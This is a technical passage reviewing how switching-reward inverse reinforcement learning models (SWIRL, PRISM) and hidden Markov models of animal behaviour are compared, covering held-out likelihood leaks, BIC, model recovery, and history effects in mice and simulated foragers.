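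A simple check for this mistake is whether the forecast probabilities of the possible choices at each step add up to 1. The smoothed weights give the visit home on trip 5 a probability of 0.96. If the forager had gone to the port on that trip and the rest of the record were the same, the smoothed weights would have given the port 0.96 too, and the two probabilities add up to 1.92.

Using the current choice alone to assign modes can do as much harm. Suppose the forager tosses a fair coin on every trip, so that no real forecast can beat ln 0.5, or −0.69. A model has two modes, each of which favours a different place with probability 0.98. If the mode for each trip is assigned using that trip's choice, it can match the choice every time, giving a score of ln 0.98, or −0.02. Holding out data does not prevent this, because the current choice also leaks into the score on the test trips.

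### What to hold out

Ke and colleagues fit their model to 80% of the trajectories and test it on the remaining 20%. Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the trajectories into five parts and, for each part, tests a model fitted to the other four. In the labyrinth experiment, ten mice supplied 238 trajectories, or about 24 each. Unless the split keeps each mouse's trajectories together, almost every test trajectory has neighbouring trajectories from the same mouse and night in the training set. A good score then shows that the model predicts further behaviour from these ten mice.

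Holding out whole sessions is a harder test, because the animal may be thirstier on another day or know the maze better. Holding out whole animals tests whether the fitted structure also applies to mice whose data were not used in fitting. Each labyrinth mouse had one seven-hour recording, so the two splits would be the same in that dataset.

Differences between animals can also look like switching. Suppose half of a group of foragers choose the port on 80% of trips, the other half choose home on 80% of trips, and none of them ever changes. A model with a single reward for the whole group scores −0.69. A switching model with two modes and no transitions between them scores about −0.50 after the first few trips, once filtering has identified the forager's type. Filtering does the same for new foragers, so the switching model keeps its advantage on them. To remove that advantage, the analyst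 has to fit the single-reward model to each animal separately.

The split also affects how certain a comparison is. A fifth of the labyrinth data is about 24,000 choices, but they come from only ten mice. Ke and colleagues ran each fit from 20 random starting points and kept the ten with the highest training likelihood, since EM can get stuck in a poor solution. The spread of those ten scores measures how much the result depends on the starting point, not how much it would change with ten other mice.

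### SWIRL on a simulated agent and on mice

Ke and colleagues compare four versions of their model, SWIRL (switching IRL). Switching is open-loop in I-1 and I-2 and closed-loop in S-1 and S-2. In the versions numbered 1, each mode's reward and policy can depend only on the current state, while in those numbered 2 they can also depend on the previous state. I-1 corresponds to the method of Zhu and colleagues and S-1 to that of Nguyen and colleagues. The baseline, MaxEnt, has one Markovian reward.

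The first test used a 25-cell gridworld in which a simulated agent could move in four directions or stay put. In home mode, the agent earned a reward at the home cell. In water mode, it earned a reward for arriving at the water cell or for leaving it, but not for staying there. It tended to switch to home mode after visiting the water and back to water mode after visiting home. Ke and colleagues generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps.

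All four versions of SWIRL predicted the held-out choices better than MaxEnt, which uses a single reward. S-1 and S-2 also assigned the held-out steps to the correct modes reliably, while I-1 and I-2 were less accurate and more variable. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately; S-1 got them wrong despite its better predictions and reliable mode assignments. S-2's results remained reasonable when the team randomly permuted up to 30% of the states and actions in the training data.

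S-2 has the same form as the simulated agent, so the experiment shows that the score can identify the right model when that model is among the candidates. Ke and colleagues made the agent's reward depend on the previous cell because they assumed that the port gives water only once per visit. But an analyst who recorded whether the port still had water could describe much the same agent with a reward that depends only on the current state.

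The labyrinth data come from an experiment Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Earlier IRL studies had used similar stretches of these data, each only 20 steps long. Ke and colleagues used 500-step trajectories and fitted three modes, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. Closed-loop switching and dependence on the previous node both raised the test score. In S-2's segmentation, visits to the port consistently came at the end of a water segment, although the model had no information about the port's location.

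S-2's water mode gives a normalised reward of 1.0 for reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving. Ke and colleagues connect the reward for leaving with the port's 90-second limit. S-3 and S-4, which used a history of three and four nodes, scored even higher than S-2. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice didn't know the whole maze and relied on a longer history to guide their decisions. That explanation is about the animals' memory and doesn't require a reward that depends on the path.

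In the last dataset, which Markowitz and colleagues published in 2023, mice wandered around an empty arena with no explicit reward. A program called MoSeq divided depth-camera video of them into "syllables", short units of behaviour such as grooming or sniffing. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most frequent syllables and merged consecutive repeats, which gave 159 trajectories of 300 steps. The state was the current syllable and the action was the next one.

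On these data, dependence on the previous syllable lowered the score, and I-1 and S-1 did better than I-2 and S-2. Closed-loop switching still helped, and S-1 scored best. The claim in Ke and colleagues' abstract that SWIRL outperforms models without history dependency therefore holds here only for history that acts through the switching rule. Dopamine levels recorded in part of the striatum provided a check that didn't rely on predicting behaviour. In two of the five modes, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.32 and 0.28, which corresponds to about 10% and 8% of variance shared.

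### Does PRISM forecast?

Sheng and colleagues' model, PRISM, scored −0.65 per choice on the labyrinth, against −0.73 for S-2. It was not compared with S-3 or S-4, which Ke and colleagues had found to be better than S-2. A more serious question is whether the −0.65 measures forecasting at all.

According to the paper, the recurrent network that sets PRISM's mode weights takes the pair (s_t, a_t) as its input at step t, which includes the action the model has to predict. Training encourages the network to use this action, because the network learns to reproduce the probability of each mode after the action, which is higher for modes that make the action likely. The paper gives no formula for the test score. If the score uses the same weights, it has the same flaw as the rule that had access to the forager's coin toss.

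A reader can use the reported scores to look for such a leak. Whatever its mode weights, a model can't give an action a higher probability than the highest that any one of its K modes gives it. In each state, these maxima add up to at most K over all actions, so dividing them by K gives probabilities that depend only on the state and add up to at most 1. A model with K modes can therefore beat the best policy based on the current state alone by at most ln K nats per choice.

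Sheng and colleagues report scores for up to six modes on both the labyrinth and BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions.

| Modes K | Labyrinth score | Gain over one mode | Robot-arm score | Gain over one mode | ln K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | | −2.522 | | 0 |
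| 2 | −0.760 | 0.11 | −1.813 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.22 | −1.430 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.28 | −1.166 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.32 | −0.969 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.35 | −0.824 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The robot-arm scores look very much like the result of a leak, because the gains are at or very near the ceiling throughout. The gain for two modes is slightly above it, so the single-reward fit must have fallen a little short of the best state-only policy. Gains this large require that the modes have almost no actions in common, that each mode is about equally likely in every state, and that the weights pick the correct mode at nearly every step. A network that is given the current action can meet these conditions by sorting the 32 actions into K groups. Without the current action, it would have to predict the group in advance, even with five or six modes, where the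 segments were so short that Sheng and colleagues could no longer interpret them.

In the labyrinth, the gains reach only about a fifth of the ceiling. Training on those data penalised rapid changes in the mode weights, which makes it harder for the model to exploit the current action. The robot-arm model had no such penalty. Sheng and colleagues also mention a preliminary variant whose mode probabilities depend on the previous mode and observation. Its log-likelihood was comparable and its reward maps were less interpretable, but the paper reports no figures. PRISM may therefore predict the mice about as well as reported. One could check this by giving the network the current state and the previous action, then recomputing the score.

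The labyrinth scores also keep rising up to six modes. Going from five modes to six adds 0.024 nats per choice, or about 12 nats over a trajectory of 500 steps. Sheng and colleagues, however, describe a plateau from four modes onwards. They use three modes, partly because the task has two obvious goals and partly to compare with SWIRL.

For the simulated test, Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories from an agent with a hidden frustration counter, so they knew how switching worked. PRISM had the best test likelihood, but the method of Zhu and colleagues, in which the next mode depends only on the current one, came close. Suppose the agent reconsiders its goal only when it meets a barrier. A model that gives each barrier the same chance of causing a switch, about 0.34, then has a log-likelihood only about 0.08 nats lower per barrier than a model that tracks the counter, and no lower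 on other steps. The method of Zhu and colleagues ignores barriers, so it should lose somewhat more, but a few moves after a switch are enough to reveal the new goal. A likelihood averaged over all steps is therefore not very sensitive to what causes the switches.

Sheng and colleagues also compared the recovered values with the true ones. They write that PRISM had the lowest error for both of the agent's goals, but their appendix table shows otherwise for one of them. Although PRISM predicted choices best, its error for the goal of reaching the destination was 2.40, higher than the 2.06 of a single-reward baseline. For the goal of giving up and returning to the start, PRISM did better, with an error of 5.60 against 6.74.

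### From the highest score to the true structure

The inference from the highest test likelihood to the true structure of the animal's motives needs four premises:

- One of the candidates is right, or at least closer to the truth than its score alone would show.
- The recorded data separate the candidates.
- The score is a real forecast.
- The winner's advantage comes from the structure under test and has no other source.

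Neither team fully applies this inference to its own results. Ke and colleagues present S-2 as their main labyrinth model although S-4 scored highest, and Sheng and colleagues present three modes although six scored higher. Simpler models are easier to interpret, but if the highest score identified the true structure, the teams would have a reason to present the higher-scoring models instead.

It is far from certain that any of the candidates is right. Apart from MaxEnt, every IRL model that Ke and colleagues fitted to the mice has discrete modes, so a win for any of them suggests that the mouse switches. They did not fit a single fixed reward over a richer state that included thirst, heading and whether the port had water. They also left out models in which several motives act at once. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior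 Modeling*, propose one of these, and three of the four authors also worked on SWIRL. In their model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of shared features called motifs:

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a) · u(t)

For freely moving mice, the weights u(t) change smoothly and several motifs can be active together, so grooming the side of the body might combine a grooming motif with a turning one. (For maze data, Wang and colleagues still assume that the mouse switches between separate strategies.) If an animal's motives blend in this way, a switching model can approximate the gradual change with a series of steps, so adding modes would improve the score even though the animal had no discrete modes. The syllable data can't distinguish blended motives from discrete modes, because MoSeq had already given each moment a single label.

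Whether the data can separate the candidates depends on what the experiment varied. At the water port, two explanations of why the mouse leaves are almost exactly equivalent. S-2 uses a reward that depends on the previous node, while the alternative uses a constant reward and the port's refill delay. In the recordings, having just had a drink and facing a dry port occur together, so predicting more visits of the same kind can't show which of them makes the mouse leave.

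SWIRL's longer histories don't solve this problem. If the 119,000 recorded steps were spread evenly over the mice's 70 hours in the experiment, each step would last about two seconds and the refill would take more than 40 steps. S-4 uses only the current node and the three before it, which can show that the mouse has just left the port but not that the port is ready again.

Preprocessing removed some of the evidence from the syllable data. A mouse might, for example, walk after a short bout of grooming and sniff after a long one. Merging repeated syllables turns each bout into a single "groom", so the next syllable looks random. Ke and colleagues attribute the lower score of the history-dependent rewards to this merging and to the removal of rare syllables, which make the time between steps irregular. In the same passage, however, they conclude that the behaviour has only Markovian dependency.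 If preprocessing hid the effect of history, the lower score is not evidence that history had no effect.

S-2 could also have scored lower because it has more parameters to estimate, even if history has a real effect. It can reproduce S-1 exactly by ignoring the previous syllable, so a lower score on new data must come from how it was fitted. With five modes, S-2 has about 2,200 more free choice probabilities than S-1. As a rule of thumb, each free parameter lowers the held-out score by about 1/(2n) nats per choice, where n is the number of training choices. Here n is about 38,000, so the extra parameters lower the score by about 0.03 nats per choice. If history improves prediction by less than that, S-2 would still score lower than S-1.

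The question of whether a score is a forecast applies mainly to PRISM. SWIRL's forward pass predicts the next choice from past choices only, although Ke and colleagues don't state exactly how they computed the test score from it.

The winner's advantage often has another possible source. In the labyrinth, one such source is the mouse's heading, which the current node doesn't show. Suppose a mouse at a junction of three corridors turns back 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. If it arrives equally often from each corridor, a model that uses only the current node gives each exit a probability of one third and scores −1.10. A model that also uses the previous node scores −0.95. This gain of 0.15 nats comes from the mouse's tendency to keep going, and it is almost twice the reported difference between PRISM and S-2. A useful baseline would be a table of how often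 the mice take each exit given the current and previous nodes, with no rewards or modes. If S-2 did no better than this table, its history-dependent reward might capture little more than the mouse's heading.

A better score can also come from the fitting procedure. On the syllable data, all four versions of SWIRL scored higher than two autoregressive hidden Markov models, and Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour. But each action in these data leads to its own next syllable, so I-1 and an ordinary autoregressive model can make the same predictions if both allow any table of next-syllable probabilities. In that case, any difference between their scores must come from how the team fitted them, for instance from the starting points or the settings, and is not evidence about whether the mice have rewards.

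A similar problem affects the claim by Zhu and colleagues that intentions change in steps. They based it on their method predicting better than the smoothly varying model of Ashwood and colleagues. In their gridworld, however, their method already predicted better when both models had only one intention, so there was nothing to switch. They attributed this to a better way of solving for the reward. Some of the advantage with two intentions may have the same cause.

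When Sheng and colleagues replaced PRISM's recurrent network with a Transformer, another type of neural network, PRISM's labyrinth score was −0.871, the same as with a single reward. The mice were the same in both cases, so the difference in score must come from the network or its training.

### What a better score can rule out

If one model predicts held-out data better than another by more than fitting error can explain, the worse model has missed something about the behaviour and can be rejected, even if the better model is also wrong.

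In the labyrinth, this is enough to reject one fixed Markovian reward over the recorded nodes. In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, the single-reward model scored −0.87 and S-2 scored −0.73. If S-2's score comes from the usual forward pass, the gap is 0.14 nats per choice, or about 70 nats per trajectory. With 127 nodes and four actions, the single-reward model has 381 free choice probabilities, and the error from estimating them with about 95,000 choices should lower its score by only about 0.002 nats per choice. Rewards on the nodes can already match almost any fixed habit, so a different fixed reward wouldn't help much either.

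The result therefore rules out a policy that depends only on the current node and is the same for all ten mice throughout the night, but it doesn't show what else matters. Mice could differ from one another while each keeps a fixed reward. They could also change as they learn, since Ke and colleagues report that they began taking the best route to the water within the first hour. Fitting each mouse separately and leaving out the first hour would test both possibilities. If a gap remained, something in each mouse's recent past would have to influence its choices, or at least carry information about whatever does.

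## Bayesian model comparison, the number of modes and model recovery

A held-out score measures how well a model predicts once the analyst has fitted it. Bayesian model comparison measures how well the model and its prior would have predicted the whole record before any fitting. For a model M with parameters θ and data D, the marginal likelihood is

p(D|M) = ∫ p(D|θ,M) · p(θ|M) dθ

A model's marginal likelihood is its likelihood averaged over the prior on its parameters. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility without an explicit penalty term, because the average includes all the parameter values that fit badly.

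### What a wide prior costs

Suppose a record of the forager has 500 trips, 50 of which follow a repeat visit, and the forager alternates on 39 of those 50. In the simple model, only the last place visited matters, so the forager alternates with probability 0.9 on every trip. The flexible model has a separate value gap g for trips that follow a repeat, which would allow repeats to cluster.

With the best value of g, the flexible model makes these choices 22 times as probable as the simple model does. But the marginal likelihood averages over g. If the prior is uniform between −w and w, the Bayes factor in favour of the flexible model is about 19/(2w). With w = 3 it is 3.2, and with w = 30 it is 0.32, which favours the simple model by about three to one. The choice of w barely changes the forecasts. After fitting, the probability of alternating after a repeat is 0.78 under both priors, so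 the held-out scores agree to at least three decimal places.

The wide prior puts 90% of its mass on gaps larger than 3 in either direction, where the forager would alternate on more than 95% of trips or fewer than 5%. An analyst who chooses this prior to avoid taking a position is therefore assuming that the animal is probably nearly deterministic.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids the choice of prior:

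BIC = −2 ln L̂ + k ln n

Here L̂ is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. The model with the lower BIC is preferred, and in large samples half the difference between two BICs is roughly the log Bayes factor. The approximation is rough enough that, in the forager example, the result depends on which trips are counted in n. Counting all 500 trips makes the two models almost exactly even, while counting only the 50 that carry information about g gives odds of 3.1 to one for the flexible model.

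Broad priors can also produce wrong results in realistic comparisons. In *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019) simulated groups of 40 learners, of whom 30 learned at different rates from good and bad surprises and ten used a single rate. When every learner was given the same broad prior, the analysis wrongly favoured the single-rate model as the more common one in 75% of simulations. Narrowing the prior helped a little but made the parameter estimates worse. Estimating the prior from the group itself gave the right answer.

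Topper and colleagues infer reward machines with a Bayesian method, but it doesn't produce a marginal likelihood to compare with a switching model's. It returns only the highest-scoring machine, and the score raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, with T between 50 and 300, so that the prior keeps some influence. At T = 200, a log-likelihood difference of 200 nats counts as 1 nat. To learn the number of machine states instead of fixing it in advance, they suggest reversible-jump sampling, a random search that can add or remove parameters as it runs.

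### Why hidden modes are awkward

Swapping the names "water mode" and "home mode" throughout a model doesn't change its predictions. A model with K modes therefore has K! equally good copies of every solution (6 for three modes, 120 for five). If a sampler moves between the copies, the average reward for "mode 1" mixes all the modes and so doesn't describe any one of them. A calculation that covers only the region around one copy underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of up to K!.

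Fits that get stuck at a local maximum of the likelihood can also distort the comparison. If this happens more often with the larger model, the comparison unfairly favours the smaller one.

A superfluous mode creates a deeper problem, because it violates BIC's assumption that the likelihood has a single peak that gets sharper in every direction as data accumulate. Suppose the forager has two modes and the analyst fits three. The third mode can stay unused, in which case its reward can take any value, or it can copy the water mode, in which case the forager can move between the two copies at any rate. Either way, the likelihood is highest across a flat region instead of at a single point. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why BIC lacks a theoretical justification for choosing the number of hidden states.

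In *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023), models with three and five states had the same predictive likelihood because the five-state model hardly visited two of its states. A prior on the transitions had favoured leaving surplus states unused. Without such a prior or a similar device, an analyst could report five modes when three would have scored as well.

BIC usually selects too many modes in data from real animals. One would expect it to select too few, because it penalises every parameter of a surplus mode, including those that have no effect on the data.

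### Extra modes that absorb misfit

BIC can favour more modes as the data grow because the true process is rarely among the candidates. Suppose an extra mode improves the fit by δ nats per choice because it captures something the model leaves out. Over n choices the gain is nδ, while BIC's penalty for k extra parameters is ½ k ln n. The gain grows faster, so with enough choices BIC will favour the extra mode however small δ is. In the labyrinth, another mode with its own reward adds as many as 381 free choice probabilities, for which BIC's penalty would be only about 0.023 nats per training choice. PRISM's sixth mode raised even the held-out score by 0.024, though this shows better prediction only if that score is a real forecast.

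In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) tested this with simulated animals. Each animal had two states, one with short steps and one with long steps, and normally a 10% chance of leaving its state at each time step. In seven scenarios they added a complication that the fitted models ignored. For each scenario they generated 100 datasets of 5,000 observations, fitted models with two to five states from 150 random starting points, and recorded how often each criterion selected two states. Besides BIC, they used Akaike's criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 per parameter and is designed for prediction, and the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which favours models whose states are easy to tell apart.

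| Complication in the simulated data | AIC chose two states | BIC chose two states | ICL chose two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% of observations are outliers | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| Step lengths with a heavier tail than the model allows | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Switching depends on the time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Individuals differ in speed | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| Dwell times are not geometric | 0% | 0% | 100% |
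| Switching depends on the last two states | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Step lengths drift within a state | 0% | 5% | 100% |

With no complication, BIC was right every time. Among the complications it coped well only with differences between individuals.

The result for dwell times matters for switching-reward models because most of them use a Markov chain for the mode. If an animal leaves a mode with a fixed probability of 0.1 per step, the length of its stay follows a geometric distribution. The most common stay is then one step, and 19% of stays last no more than two. Real bouts of drinking or exploring may have a more regular length, which a model can imitate with an extra mode. If the animal passes through two copies of the mode in turn, leaving each with probability 0.2, the average stay is still ten steps but only 4% last two steps or fewer. In the simulations of Pohle and colleagues, the three-state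 model used its extra state in this way. It replaced the short-step state, whose true mean step length was 0.5, with two similar states whose means averaged 0.54 and 0.47. An analyst who finds two modes with nearly the same reward map should therefore suspect that the dwell times are not geometric before claiming a new motive.

The time-of-day scenario is more relevant to what drives the behaviour, because the analyst has left out a variable in the world, as the richer-state account proposes. An analyst who fits switching rewards to a mouse with one fixed reward, but whose thirst varies, can expect to find multiple modes, and a longer recording may justify more of them. In that case, a large Bayes factor for three modes over one is not evidence that the mouse has three motives.

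ICL did much better than BIC here, partly because the two simulated states produced very different movements. Pohle and colleagues warn that resting and foraging can produce very similar steps, and ICL did much worse than BIC in two further simulations with overlapping states. Motives can overlap in the same way. For example, a mouse heading for water and a mouse heading home share much of their route.

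Pohle and colleagues also analysed 25,103 hourly positions from a muskox tracked for nearly three years. Three states matched resting, foraging and travelling, but nine states, the most they tried, gave the best BIC. In the five-state model, two states had average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres. The collar's error was about 10 metres, so the difference between these states may have been due to measurement error. The residuals also showed a daily rhythm that none of the models included. The team recommends deciding beforehand which numbers of states are plausible, inspecting what each added state does, checking the residuals, and using the criteria only as guidance. If several models remain reasonable, they recommend reporting all of them.

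Later methods penalise surplus states directly. *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) samples the number of states by reversible jump and uses a prior that pushes the states' parameters apart. Dupont and colleagues penalise states that the animal rarely occupies and states that nearly coincide. In simulations with three true states, the version of their method that allows for covariates chose the right number more than 85% of the time in ten of twelve settings. BIC did better in two settings with 5,000 observations, but its success rate in those settings halved with 12,000, as one would expect if longer records lead BIC to add more states to make up for misfit. When individuals moved differently within the same state, the two versions of Dupont and colleagues' method succeeded only 23% and 67% of the time with 12,000 observations. The simulations allowed at most four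 states, so no method could overestimate the number by more than one.

On hourly positions from eight narwhals, the new method selected two states, BIC five, and AIC eight, the largest number considered. Dupont and colleagues call the agreement between their method's two versions strong evidence that two behavioural states best explain the movement. But both versions are designed to merge similar states, so their agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest. The team says the slower state may cover foraging, resting and socialising. Two is a reasonable count of the ways these whales moved, but they could have had more than two motives.

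### When individuals follow different models

With several animals, the simplest approach is to sum each model's log marginal likelihood over the group, which is equivalent to multiplying the individual Bayes factors. This assumes that the same model is right for every animal. *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* considers that reasonable for a basic physiological mechanism that is unlikely to vary. The assumption is much less reasonable for strategies, which may differ between animals.

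Suppose the data from each of nine foragers favour the habit model by 2 nats, and the data from a tenth favour the switching model by 30. The sum favours switching by 12 nats, or odds of about 160,000 to one, even though nine of the ten foragers are better described by the habit model. A random-effects comparison instead lets each individual have its own model and estimates how common each model is in the population. Its usual summary is the exceedance probability, which is the probability that a given model is more common than any other. In a large sample this can approach 1 even if the winning model describes barely more than half of the animals, so the estimated frequencies should be reported with it.

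Piray and colleagues tested how outliers affect model comparison by taking the simulated learner with the strongest evidence for the minority model and adding one to three copies of it to groups of 40. The method that assumed a single model for everyone was very sensitive to the copies, while the random-effects methods were robust. Their own method estimates the parameters and the model frequencies together, so each animal influences the group average of a model's parameters only to the extent that the model seems to describe that animal. This also addresses the problem of the broad prior. However, the method needs data from enough animals, and the labyrinth data have ten mice.

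### Model recovery

Analysts can test their whole model comparison procedure, whatever the criterion, on data from a known model. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend simulating data from every candidate model, fitting every candidate to each simulated dataset, and tabulating which model wins. In the resulting confusion matrix, the rows are the models that generated the data and the columns are the models that won. If the procedure always picks the correct model, all the wins lie on the diagonal.

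Their example has five models of a person choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. One model chooses at random. The most complex model learns the value of each machine and tends to repeat past choices. With noisy simulated choices, BIC always recovered the random model but recovered the most complex one only 30% of the time.

For someone with real data, the more useful number is the probability that the winning model generated the data. With equal prior odds on the five models, Bayes' rule gives 54% for the random model and 97% for the complex one, because the random model often won on data generated by other models, whereas the complex model almost never did. A model with a poor recovery rate can therefore be more believable when it wins. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less noisy, the models became much easier to tell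 apart, so the simulations should use parameter values like those fitted to the animals.

Model recovery can show that two models are nearly equivalent before anyone runs an experiment. For example, if the open-loop forager disobeys its mode on 2% of trips, its true model should fit 500 trips better than the last-place model by about 4.5 nats. The BIC penalty for the extra lapse parameter is 3.1 nats, which leaves an expected margin of only about 1.4 nats, so the true model would lose in many records. With one lapse in 10,000 trips, it would almost always lose. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* argues that if a simple model and a complex one can generate the same data, a good procedure should choose the simple one, even when the complex one produced the data. This is a sensible rule for describing data, but it means that the winning model may not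 be the mechanism behind the behaviour.

A clean diagonal shows that the task, the amount of data and the criterion can separate the listed models if one of them is true. It doesn't show what happens when none of them describes the animal. For example, if the list contains a switching model and a habit model, but the mouse has one fixed reward and a slowly changing thirst, one of the two models will still win. The remedy is to also simulate data from plausible mechanisms that the analyst does not intend to fit and record which candidate wins, which adds rows to the table without adding columns. Pohle and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, and the usual winner was a model with too many states.

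Wilson and Collins therefore also advise simulating the winning model with its fitted parameters and analysing the simulated behaviour exactly like the real behaviour. The best tests use patterns that the fit did not target, such as how long the forager's runs of repeats last. The model should generate its own history, because if it receives the animal's real past before each forecast, its forecasts can show patterns that it could never produce on its own.

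### The mice with two levers

*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* combines most of these steps. Mice chose between two levers, one that delivered sugar water on 70% of presses and one that delivered it on 10%. The two probabilities swapped without a signal after the mouse had chosen the better lever 10 to 32 times.

The Q-learning model updates only the value of the lever that the mouse has just pressed. The inference model tracks the probability that each lever is currently the good one, so a reward on the right also lowers the probability for the left. An ideal observer would multiply the odds that a lever is the good one by seven after a reward there, since 0.7/0.1 = 7, and divide them by three after a missing reward. In the best-fitting inference model, however, a missing reward had no effect on the belief beyond the drift towards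 even odds that followed every trial.

An inference model had the best BIC in every session from all ten mice. In the recovery test, the procedure mixed up variants within a family but seldom mixed up Q-learning and inference models. The inference model's match to the mice's switching patterns is not a fully independent check, because the models were fitted to those same choices and received the mice's actual choices and outcomes before each prediction.

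Dopamine recordings from five mice gave a more independent test. When a mouse changed levers and got a reward, the dopamine response depended on whether its previous press, on the other lever, had been rewarded. Inference predicts this, but plain Q-learning does not, because it keeps the two levers' histories separate.

The choice of competing model matters here because a counterfactual Q-learner, which lowers the value of one lever whenever the other delivers a reward, behaves much like a mouse that uses inference. This equivalence is only approximate, unlike the one that Beron and colleagues proved. The main comparison left out the counterfactual learner because of this similarity. A supplementary comparison included it and still favoured inference, but the large gap in the main results is between inference and a learner that cannot use the outcome at one lever to update the value of the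 other.

The researchers then destroyed excitatory cells in the ventral hippocampus on both sides of the brain in five mice and compared them with three sham-operated mice, keeping the model parameters from before the operation. After the lesion, the inference model described the mice's switching less well, Q-learning described it better, and the fit of other strategies hardly changed. If the lesion had only made the mice sloppier, both models should have fit worse. In other mice, a lesion on one side left behaviour intact but removed the signature of inference from dopamine on that side, so a change in the animals' choices cannot explain the loss of that signature.

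BIC could only rank formulas for the behaviour of intact mice. The lesions showed that mice need the lesioned tissue to carry information from one lever to the other, but can manage simpler learning without it. This makes it harder to dismiss the inference model as one that fit only because it was flexible. The tissue might represent two contexts, or it might help to maintain a running difference in value between the levers, as a counterfactual learner would, and the lesions do not distinguish between these possibilities. The activity of 592 hippocampal neurons recorded in three mice differed between the two contexts whichever lever the mouse pressed, but a signal for "left is currently better" would also differ between them.

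Both families of model also give the mouse the same unchanging reward, sugar water, and differ only in what the mouse remembers. The study therefore compared two versions of the richer-state account. It did not fit a model in which the mouse's wants switch, so its confusion matrix has no column for one.

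## Does the past act on behaviour, or does a hidden state persist?

All the models of the lever-pressing mice let the last press and its outcome influence the next choice, but in many records it is unclear whether such an influence exists. When an animal's recent choices predict its next one, the animal may be responding to those choices. Alternatively, a slowly changing hidden state, such as thirst or attention, may bias neighbouring choices in the same direction, making them similar even though none affects another.

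The past affects what the agent does next under closed-loop switching, a path-dependent reward or a literal habit, but not under open-loop switching. The richer-state account allows both possibilities, because the extra state may depend on what the agent did, as when a port stays empty because the forager emptied it, or change regardless, as the weather does.

### Two foragers that repeat themselves

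Consider a forager that goes to the port on 80% of trips in warm weather and on 20% in cool weather. The weather has a 5% chance of changing between trips, and nothing else affects the choice. Code a visit to the port as +1 and a visit home as −1. The average code is then 0.6 in warm weather and −0.6 in cool weather, and the correlation between the weather on successive trips is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The average product of two successive codes is

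0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324

and the probability of visiting the same place twice running is (1 + 0.324)/2, or 0.662.

A second forager ignores the weather and repeats its last visit with probability 0.662. An analyst who predicts each visit from the previous one will fit the same rule to both foragers. But if a fallen branch kept each forager away from the port on one trip, only the second would behave differently afterwards.

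Looking back two visits distinguishes these two foragers. After two visits in a row to the same place, the weather-driven forager goes there again 73% of the time, because two matching visits are better evidence about the weather than one. After a change of place, it repeats only 52% of the time. The forager with the habit repeats 66% of the time in both cases. As with the open-loop forager's clustered repeats, this test rules out only a habit that depends on one visit, since a habit that depends on more visits could reproduce both of the weather-driven forager's percentages.

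Persistence also makes a record less informative than its length suggests. For estimating the overall share of visits to the port, 500 trips by the weather-driven forager give about as much information as 67 independent ones, so an analyst who treats the trips as independent will report a standard error 2.7 times too small. *Quantifying uncertainty in drift diffusion models of decision making under temporal dependence* (Riegner, Schwartzman and Reinagel, 2026) addresses this problem for models of choices and reaction times. It keeps the simple model, which treats trials as independent, but computes standard errors that allow for dependence between them. These standard errors guard against overconfidence in an estimate but don't identify the source of the dependence.

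### A drifting criterion

Much of the research on this confound uses perceptual decision tasks, such as smelling a mixture of two odours and going left or right depending on which is stronger. In the standard model, the subject compares a noisy impression of the stimulus with a criterion, the threshold for choosing one side over the other. If the criterion drifts, the subject favours one side for a while and then the other.

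Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated such subjects. Their model of the drifting term x is

x_t = b + a · x_(t−1) + random noise

where a sets how long a fluctuation lasts. The log odds of a response are x_t plus a weight times the stimulus and another weight times the previous response. They generated five datasets of 50 agents with 5,000 trials each, using different values of a and of the noise, and set the weight on the previous response to zero. Agents with a fixed criterion showed no tendency to repeat themselves. Agents with a fluctuating criterion did, and the apparent effect grew as the fluctuations became stronger and longer. The fluctuations also made the agents look less sensitive to the stimulus than they were, since they responded differently to identical stimuli.

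In a second set of simulations, the previous response had a real effect, with a weight of 0.5. Fits that assumed a fixed criterion overestimated this weight whenever the criterion drifted. The team's model estimates the drift along with the weights and pools information across subjects, and its estimates of the weight were consistent with 0.5 in every condition, including the one without drift. With only 500 trials per subject, the estimated path of the criterion correlated with the true path at about 0.84 on average in a representative dataset.

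This success depends on two assumptions in the fitted model that also held for the simulated agents. Each response affects only the next trial, and the drift is smooth and random. If the model instead let the effects of past responses last for dozens of trials, those effects could account for much of the drift, for the same reason that a long habit can imitate the weather-driven forager.

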